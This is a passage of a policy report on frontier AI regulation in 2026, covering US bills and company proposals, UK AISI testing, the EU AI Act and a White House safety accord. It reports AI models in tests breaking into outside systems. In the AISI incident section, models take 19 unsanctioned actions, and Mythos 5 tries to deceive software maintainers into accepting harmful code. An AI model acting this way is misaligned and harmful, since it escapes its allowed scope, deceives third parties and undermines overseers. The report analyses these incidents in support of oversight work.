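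In return, the draft would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. The override would expire three years after the law passed, and it would not affect general laws, ordinary lawsuits or state rules on how people use or deploy AI. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, said this "strikes the right balance between innovation and consumer protection".

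The balance depends on a line between development and use that is hard to draw. If a state required companies to train chatbots not to encourage self-harm, a company could call that a rule about development, and the state could call it a rule about what children use. A clearer case is the California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The draft would override it, Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

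The three-year limit is a useful safeguard for the states, since they would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. But CAISI would spend part of that time setting up the licensing system. The draft authorises $100 million a year for the institute from 2027 to 2029.

OpenAI called the draft "a productive step forward". Anthropic's own conditions imply that the draft was too weak to justify overriding state law. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of Anthropic's plans, calls for the government to have more power to block dangerous models than any existing proposal in Congress offered. The White House, however, was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

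### What the other developers wanted

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The industry would provide most of the money. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models counted as frontier models, which would leave out start-ups and universities whose models scored lower.

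Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, even if it came from abroad or had open weights. This requirement amounts to approval power, and on this point Hassabis went further than OpenAI and was more definite than Anthropic. He also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

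Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) called the idea "politically astute". An administration that had just ruled out licensing in its own order might accept a private body that started with voluntary reviews. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal. This commits them to little, since the compulsory stage would come later, and Altman had lobbied against required approvals only six weeks before. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped the body would be running by the end of the year. His paper is weak evidence of what Google would support, because he wrote it in a personal capacity and had stepped down as chief executive by early August.

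Musk, whose xAI had become part of SpaceX, wanted competitors to review each other's models for a week or two before release. The government would step in only if a company ignored a security problem that a rival had found. He thought officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge a model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

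Rivals have the skill and would be keen to find faults. But they would also see each other's products early, and could exaggerate a danger to delay a competitor or overlook one in the hope of the same favour later. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about threats but not unreleased models, and xAI isn't a member.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that someone must assess frontier models before release, but complained to Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, that the government had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He thought officials had been right to act on a security concern about Fable, but that export controls were the only tool they had. Smith wanted better tools and fairly light regulation, but didn't say whether those tools should include a veto.

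Meta was the least interested in a new gatekeeper. In June the White House was pressing it to join the voluntary reviews, according to a New York Times report cited by The Next Web (2026). In August Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay that called the concentration of power the biggest risk from AI (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). He described a "balance of power as the foundation of safety" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026).

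The worry about concentration is serious, but spreading a dangerous ability widely doesn't obviously make it safer. If many people have a model that helps design a virus, the defenders among them can't offset the harm one attacker could do. The essay came out days after Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test.

### A hacking risk two weeks before launch

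To see how these rules differ, suppose a developer plans to launch a model in two weeks and is large enough that every law and proposal applies to it. An outside tester finds that the model can break into the control systems of power stations and that its filters often fail to prevent this. The company still wants to launch on time.

Under SB 53, whether the launch is legal depends mostly on what the company has promised. If its published framework rules out releasing a model with this ability and weak filters, a launch would break the law, and California's Attorney General could seek a penalty. If the framework leaves the decision to management, the launch may be legal. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part in it. It doesn't have to report the finding as an incident, because nothing has happened yet.

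Under Executive Order 14409, a company can decline to take part, so the government may never hear about the problem. If the company takes part, officials can use their early access to find the weakness and can ask for a delay, but the order doesn't let them require one. They would have to use another law for that, as they did with the export controls on Fable.

OpenAI's plan would send the finding to CAISI, which would recommend a fix or a delay. The company could refuse and launch, but it would have to publish the finding and its reasons, and anyone harmed by a later attack could sue. Having to explain that decision to customers who run power stations would probably discourage most companies from launching. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. As written, that rule wouldn't affect this model, because it has undergone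 such an evaluation, even though the result was terrible.

Anthropic's framework is less clear than its reputation suggests about whether the government could stop a launch. The evaluator could publish its concerns, and a law based on the main option would let an agency act on a finding of catastrophic risk. But that option refers to models "as deployed", and its remedies are fines, a ban on the developer's further models, and restrictions on models already in use. Read literally, it would give the agency a stronger case after a launch than before it. The threat of these remedies might be enough to make the company wait. Legislators who wanted the agency to be able to stop a launch would need to say so in the law, which would fit Anthropic's stated aim of letting the government block dangerous deployments.

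Only the later stage of Hassabis's plan would clearly stop this launch, because the model would fail a required test. The harm from a delay would depend on how long the repair takes. Anthropic repaired Fable's safeguards in about two weeks, so in a similar case the company might lose little by waiting.

### Seventeen models out of twenty

Testing models before release also requires enough testers. In an example with invented numbers, five developers each release four models a year, so CAISI receives 20. It has two teams, and each needs six weeks per model, so together they finish about 17 a year (2 × 52 ÷ 6 ≈ 17.3). Under OpenAI's deadline, the other three launch untested.

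CAISI could skip the three least worrying models, and the loss might then be small. The calculation also assumes that models arrive at regular intervals, but rival developers tend to launch at around the same time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released models within about a month of each other last summer. If four models arrived in the same week, the two teams would finish two after six weeks and the other two after 12. With a deadline of eight weeks, two of the four would launch untested, even if the teams were idle for the rest of the season.

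A third team would raise capacity to 26 models a year, which is enough on average. If each developer instead doubled its releases to eight a year, two teams would still finish only 17 of the 40 models. OpenAI wanted CAISI to set thresholds for when a new version of a model needs retesting, which would help with small updates.

Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, instead of automatically allowing the launch. In the original example, this would prevent companies from launching untested models, but after a year the two teams would have a backlog of about eight weeks, and it would keep growing. Companies could then reasonably complain that a shortage of civil servants was delaying their products. An extension therefore works only if Congress also pays for enough testers.

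The default matters because it determines who suffers from a shortage of testers. If models launch automatically, the public does, and companies have less reason to care whether CAISI has enough staff. Companies will probably lobby for more testers if their models must wait. OpenAI asked for more testers anyway, which counts in its favour.

Khan thinks $100 million a year would go mostly to experts, who can earn far more at the companies they test, and to classified computing facilities. She also questions OpenAI's plan to build up a network of private assessors. The government uses private assessors in other fields because it has too many products to check, but there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the work themselves.

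### What changed in September

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before adjourning in December. The Next Web reported that the request included compulsory pre-deployment alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. That seems to be a misreading. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's post, mentions such a requirement only as a step the company had adopted for its own Astra model before wider internal use. Lehane didn't ask Congress to impose it on everyone or ask for a government veto.

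In its June blueprint, OpenAI wanted companies to report serious incidents involving deployed models. That rule would not have covered the July hack of Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet deployed the models involved. In the September post, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for misaligned behaviour during development and to warn any organisation whose systems a model had broken into. It had first made a similar request to California in August.

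Lehane also wanted governments to agree on safety standards that would determine when development should slow or stop. He wrote that OpenAI would put meeting those standards ahead of faster progress if it had to choose. Until governments agreed, he wanted the leading developers to write their own voluntary standards.

His tone towards the states had changed too. In July he had told them not to carry out highly technical reviews. Now he wanted them to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar", and he endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed:

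- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would make AI auditors register and meet rules on independence and transparency.
- AB 1864 would make companies that produce DNA to order, and makers of desktop machines that do the same, follow federal screening standards. This would make it harder to turn a chatbot's advice into a real virus.
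- SB 1119 is Adam's Law, the bill on children and companion chatbots that OpenAI had already endorsed.

OpenAI's endorsement of SB 813 is the most interesting, because the company still preferred that the federal government set the rules for assessors. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in what models could do. That reason is believable, given what OpenAI's own models had done in July. Endorsing a bill after it has passed is also easier than helping it through a difficult committee.

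Lehane did not repeat the request to override state laws, but he endorsed the blueprint that contains it, so OpenAI had probably not dropped the request.

### Do these rules protect the companies that proposed them?

Critics said the companies supported these rules because large developers could comply more easily than smaller competitors. Axios noted in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated testing system requires. A smaller competitor would have to build all of that. The Next Web made the same point about OpenAI's September list, arguing that rich developers already do everything on it.

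The unpublished federal framework shows how an established company can benefit even without a law. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics worried the government might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start", because smaller labs couldn't read a framework that larger ones had reviewed at the White House.

The companies' main reply is that their rules would not apply to small developers, which is a strong answer to the simplest version of the charge. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would fall far below both Anthropic's threshold and the House draft's, and Lehane wanted the federal rules to apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories".

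The thresholds help a company less when it is about to cross them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testing, audits and reports cost $20 million a year. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.1%. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. Charging each company according to its revenue would reduce this difference. Anthropic proposed this for penalties but did not say how companies would share the ordinary compliance costs.

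A test that every frontier model must pass would be hardest on developers of open models, who can't add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded. It would be easier on Google, which sells its best models without releasing their weights. There is a good safety reason for this difference, though, because a flaw in an open model is permanent. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed a letter in July supporting open models, so not every large developer was trying to get rid of them.

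Another reply is that the proposals would burden the companies that made them. OpenAI's notice rule covers the kind of break-in that had just embarrassed it. Anthropic proposed fines that would grow with its worldwide revenue. It also kept asking for mandatory testing after the government had taken its best products off the market, which a company that merely expected friendly regulators would be unlikely to do.

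But Anthropic's version of the power to block would have protected it in June. The government would have needed a published evaluation or another specific violation, might have had to persuade a court, and would have had to treat Fable like other models with the same abilities. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors dislike products that can suddenly become unavailable. So the companies could sincerely want safer AI and also want protection from the Trump administration's ad hoc decisions.

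The companies also point out, correctly, that both plans asked for more than the law required. OpenAI proposed that developers submit models to a government test before release, which no American law required. Anthropic wanted independent evaluators, which SB 53 does not require. A company that only wanted to write its current habits into law could have stopped at SB 53. Still, a demanding new duty can also be convenient for a company, especially if it comes with an override of state laws that might have required more.

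The most serious version of the charge concerns who writes the tests. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its methods with the developers, using measurements the developers supply. Some developer involvement is unavoidable because most of the expertise is inside the companies. But even when a law looks neutral, whether any model ever fails its tests can depend on a benchmark that nobody outside the field reads.

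The three plans differ a lot on how independent evaluators would be from the companies. Hassabis wanted the standards body to consult developers at first but eventually write secret tests, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass. Anthropic suggested pooled funding, random assignment and a waiting period before evaluators could take jobs at companies they had reviewed. OpenAI wanted CAISI to recruit researchers from industry temporarily, and Khan found no rules in its blueprint on conflicts of interest when those researchers return to industry.

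## 2025–2026: voluntary testing in Britain and binding duties in Europe

The European Union had been applying some binding rules for ten months when OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for binding rules in June 2026. Britain had been promising binding rules of its own for two years, but AISI still depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

### The bill that never appeared

Ministers first intended a narrow bill. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that it would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. In early 2025 the government agreed with a parliamentary committee that Britain needed a law specific to AI. It promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee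 report*.

In July 2025 Feryal Clark, a technology minister, was still telling Parliament that the government would legislate. But by February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was saying he had "seen no reason" to reform AISI's institutional design to improve its access, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

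The reported reasons for the delay had little to do with testing. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to align with the Trump administration, and feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported that they wanted a larger bill that also covered copyright. That was bound to take longer, because musicians and publishers were already fighting the government over the use of their work to train AI.

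The government never published a draft bill, so the frontier developers could not attack specific clauses as they had in California. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on 13 October at which MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with AISI. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had just told the same MPs why they had left over safety. The hearing did not persuade the committee that voluntary cooperation was enough.

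AI companies may be friendlier to regulation in private. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, told MPs that some people in the AI labs had told his government "that intervention is needed", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This account is second-hand, and "intervention" could mean almost anything. But OpenAI and Anthropic had requested mandatory evaluation in Washington, so they would find it awkward to oppose the same kind of evaluation in London.

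### What AISI gets by asking

Narayan made his fullest defence of the voluntary system on 8 July 2026, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained models before release by passing a law. Britain was the only other country that could evaluate the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, he said, because it had hired people whose help the companies wanted. He did not rule out a law, but he saw no point in replacing a method that worked unless the new one would work better.

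It is a good argument, but his list of companies leaves out Meta and xAI, whose access he had declined to discuss in January. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds had complained that AISI's testing did not prevent xAI's chatbot, Grok, from producing more than three million sexualised images, as Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Compulsory testing would have helped only if the tests had covered that harm.

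Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, pressed Narayan on how much AISI had been able to check. He said AISI had been unable to verify how well the safeguards worked in the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan replied that AISI had evaluated the models and offered the committee more detail. They could both be right, since a tester can run many tests in a week and still not test the version that customers will use. Narayan himself called Britain's access "very tenuous". Two months later, news emerged that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1.

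When companies do cooperate, AISI can get extensive access to their models. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September, AISI tested it with the filters against hacking switched off, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

Some of AISI's newer agreements also cover effects on ordinary users. In December 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its partnership with AISI to study, among other things, models that follow their instructions correctly but harm the user's wellbeing. Microsoft's agreement of May 2026 includes research on how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations. These are only research agreements. If AISI found that a chatbot handled suicidal users badly, it could tell the company and publish a paper, but the company would decide what to change.

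### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Three weeks after Narayan's evidence, AISI had an accident of its own. Between 25 and 28 July, during an exercise comparing an old practice network with a new one, two of the seven models being tested left the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Runs | Unsanctioned actions |
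|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2, both in one run |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 19, in 10 runs |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainers of a public software project into accepting harmful code. One maintainer spotted it and refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, though it admitted that several came close and that avoiding harm in those cases depended on an alert person.

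The tested models had open internet access and ran without the developers' filters against hacking, which is not how customers get them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution. AISI thinks this mistake contributed to what happened but doesn't fully explain it, because models also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. It could not tell how far the models treated the situation as a fictional exercise.

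AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built a system to monitor the tests live. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its work at the end of September, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. It ran the GPT-6 Astra tests as simulations, so that nothing the model tried could reach a real system.

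### Did the tests make the case for compulsion?

eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) argued in August that incidents like this could strengthen the case for making outside testing compulsory. They do in one way. A public tester had found behaviour that it had never seen before, in models from two companies, and it published the result with the companies' names. If that knowledge is valuable, it is odd to let a company decide whether the government may have it.

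But a law that forced companies to hand over unprotected models would be only as safe as the body that received them, and AISI had just lost track of one for three days. Compulsory tests before release would not have prevented that incident or OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, since both happened during tests. These events more directly support rules for the testing itself, covering containment, monitoring and prompt reporting, whoever does it.

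Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency that funds AI work.

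Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to their risk. It complained that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their models, who are less able to find or fix faults. Its examples included sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause. The proposed law would be far broader than the one Labour had promised for a handful of companies, and would cover the discrimination and privacy problems that AISI dropped when it changed its name in 2025.

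The Commons business committee's bill would look quite different. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, most of them about frontier models. The government can't compel access to a model, require a report of an incident, or halt a release. The committee also noted that companies don't have to act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from their own. By the end of the year, two committees agreed that Britain needed a law but wanted it to do largely different things, which made it easier for ministers to put off a decision.

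Policy institutes also disagree about who should hold any new powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* favours a narrow, flexible bill but warns that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). These positions are partly compatible, since a separate regulator could demand access to a model and AISI could test it.

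The government, which had seen no reason for reform, became slightly more open to it. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later Lord Wood, answering for the Foreign Office, repeated that existing regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use. That works for a hiring tool, which has an employer and a regulator, but the point of use is hard to identify in a case like Mythos 5 targeting strangers on the internet.

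### Burnham puts the world first

On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that AI might be approaching a point at which it could improve itself with little or no human direction. AISI had written to him the day before that, on the present course, AI might outrun people's ability to oversee it, though it stressed how uncertain this was. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles that he wants other countries to accept:

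- People can control AI, and can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that, when asked about a British bill, he indicated that the international principles should come first. The government has set no timetable for a bill.

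The third principle could matter most to the companies, because Burnham suggested that the independent experts might be embedded in the labs. That would go further than AISI's current access. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and planned to speak to Sam Altman. So far he has only asked the companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, as Rishi Sunak did at Bletchley in 2023.

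The case for going to the G20 first is that Britain has little power over companies that train their models elsewhere. In June, American export controls briefly barred all foreigners from Anthropic's best models, a ban that, as written, included AISI's staff. A few weeks later, Oxford researchers warned MPs that Britain could not count on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). A British law that annoyed Washington might put that access at greater risk.

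But the G20 includes the United States. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, hours before Burnham called there for global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Any agreement Trump would sign may contain little. A place without a dominant AI industry also doesn't have to wait for a global agreement, because the EU legislated without American consent and most of the American companies went along with it.

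### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, provide the information needed by businesses that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from some of these duties unless the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

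The law presumes such a risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. They must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

All of that is very general, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to comply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is only for the most powerful models, and works roughly like this:

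1. The company writes a safety framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk, and gives it to the Commission's AI Office.
2. Before release, it tests the model for four dangers, which are help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
3. It brings in independent evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified.
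4. It releases the model only if the risks meet its criteria.
5. It sends the AI Office a detailed report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim one first.
6. It reports serious incidents within deadlines that run from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

The AI Office doesn't approve releases. A company that sets lax criteria can pass its own test, much as it can under California's SB 53, although the AI Office can challenge a framework that falls short of the Act. The European code is stricter than SB 53 in requiring outside evaluators. The fourth danger it covers, manipulation, is a risk to ordinary users, while the rest of the code is about catastrophes.

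### Who signed, and who didn't

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds every company that sells AI in Europe. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and those that don't sign have to show it some other way and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed, though Google complained that the Act and the code might slow down AI in Europe.

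Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He had a point about the detail, since the Act doesn't say, for example, that a company must hire outside evaluators. But a code that only repeated the Act would be useless. Meta was still bound by the Act's duties, so refusing mainly let it argue for its own interpretation of them.

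xAI signed the safety and security chapter and rejected the other two. It called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. This is surprising if one expects companies to dislike safety rules most. Testing a model for weapons risks, though, costs a frontier developer some staff time and overlaps with what it has already promised to do. Copyright rules can restrict the data that goes into every model it trains. In this case "innovation" seems to have meant access to other people's work.

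### How Europe loosened the Act

In July 2025, shortly before the duties for general-purpose models began, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Sweden's prime minister and a trade association whose members include Apple, Google and Meta had also asked for a delay. The Trump administration was pressing Brussels to ease its digital rules more generally.

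In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, grading students and deciding who gets a loan. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for most of them, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. They also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

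The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. That was true, and it is hard for a hospital, for example, to comply without them. Still, the delay most hurts job applicants and borrowers, who can do little to protect themselves from a biased system. The frontier developers kept nearly all their duties. That makes sense given who was lobbying, because Airbus and its co-signatories mostly use AI in their businesses and were worried about the rules on use.

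### Comparing the two routes

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. If a company breaks the rules or refuses to give access for an evaluation, the office can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

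| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What officials see | The model itself, sometimes with filters off, and some company staff and documents | Mainly the company's documents, with a right to demand access to the model |
| When they see it | Usually before release, often for a short time | The main report at release, and the model when the AI Office asks |
| Incidents | The company chooses whether to tell AISI | The company must report serious ones |
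| If a company refuses | Nothing happens | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the market |

Britain's approach gives testers better evidence than Europe's. A developer's own report contains only what the developer already knows, while AISI found behaviour in July that neither it nor the companies had seen in that form. Britain is also faster just before a launch, when testing matters most. The EU's AI Office has to give reasons and set a deadline when it demands a model for evaluation, and customers may have been using the model for weeks by the time the office has an answer.

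It also needs people who know what to do with the model once they receive it. The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also handle research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the Act, and the unit for the safety of frontier models is one of several. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into frontier testing and cyber defence together, though the Prime Minister's Office doesn't say how much of that AISI will get.

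European officials have more power than British ones when a company refuses to have a model tested. Anthropic could keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI without breaking any rule or even giving a public reason. A company that refused to let the AI Office evaluate a model on sale in Europe would risk a fine large enough to matter to its shareholders. The threat is limited because a company can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. European officials then have a much weaker claim to examine the model, and if it is open, people elsewhere can still use it in ways that harm Europeans.

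Ministers in London have worried that compulsion would make companies less willing to cooperate with AISI. In September 2026, a few weeks after the AI Office gained its power to fine, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra with filters off. Exposure to European fines did not stop the company from volunteering a model to British testers, which gives some reason to doubt the ministers' view. This is only one case, and companies might react differently to a British fine. But it suggests that Britain could give another body the power to demand models while AISI continues to work with companies voluntarily.

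## September–December 2026: a White House pledge and doubts about the institute's independence

On 28 September 2026, the British government repeated that existing regulators would deal with most AI. The next day, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing that American AI companies should police themselves. The accord consists of one page of text and one of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

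"Super Intelligence" in the title means AI. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but Trump uses it for the whole field. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with the new term and asked Congress to write it into law. The reason seems to be presentation, since a grander name suits Trump's claim that the technology will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. The term doesn't indicate that a system is dangerous, because it covers even spam filters. The new terminology also explains why the American institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

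### Four layers of controls

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. It describes four layers that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The areas include hacking, biological risks and chemical threats. The company also makes sure that its models don't break into other systems.
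2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, hears from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. But American law also requires listed companies to publish their accounts with the auditor's opinion, and a public body inspects the audit firms. The Accord has no equivalent of either.

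The first layer improves on pre-deployment evaluation in one respect, because it covers training. OpenAI was still testing its models internally when they broke into Hugging Face, so a government test just before launch might have come too late. Mascellino links the wording about break-ins to such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems from test environments.

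The board committee could be the most useful layer. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger, and another internal team reporting to the same executives might not have helped. Directors who heard the warnings themselves might have acted on them. A board committee would work less well at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors.

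The Accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments, which also covered privacy, discrimination and children. Its examples are all about security, though the phrase "areas like" allows for other topics.

### What the signatures commit the companies to

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who negotiated legally binding security agreements with companies, criticizes its wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He explains that agreements of the kind he negotiated must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers. Martin writes that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can ever show that a company has broken a promise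 worded that way.

He slightly overstates how weak the language is, because the signatories end by writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But he is right about enforcement, since the text contains no penalty and gives no official the job of checking compliance. On legislation, the signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

California law might still make part of the pledge enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If OpenAI wrote the four layers into its framework and then skipped the audit, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty. OpenAI could avoid that risk by leaving the layers out of its framework.

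Martin's broader objection is that the Accord doesn't change companies' financial incentives. A company has a business reason to move staff and computing power to safety only if the extra spending earns as much there as it would on making models more capable. Huang took the opposite view at the White House, saying, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict." He is partly right, since a bank won't buy a model that attacks third parties. But customers can reward only the safety they can see, and a rival that skips a month of checks may win them first.

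The companies also benefited that day. They promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which competitors might hesitate to do because of antitrust law. Amodei had recently asked the government to waive those restrictions for safety work. Martin thinks Trump's signature could be read as a signal that federal enforcers would tolerate such meetings, though nobody has confirmed this. Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres that day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

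Reactions mostly depended on whether people saw the Accord as a complete solution or a first step. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei called it only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the Accord as a path towards self-regulation that left other questions open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that it would need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

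### The Senate passes nothing

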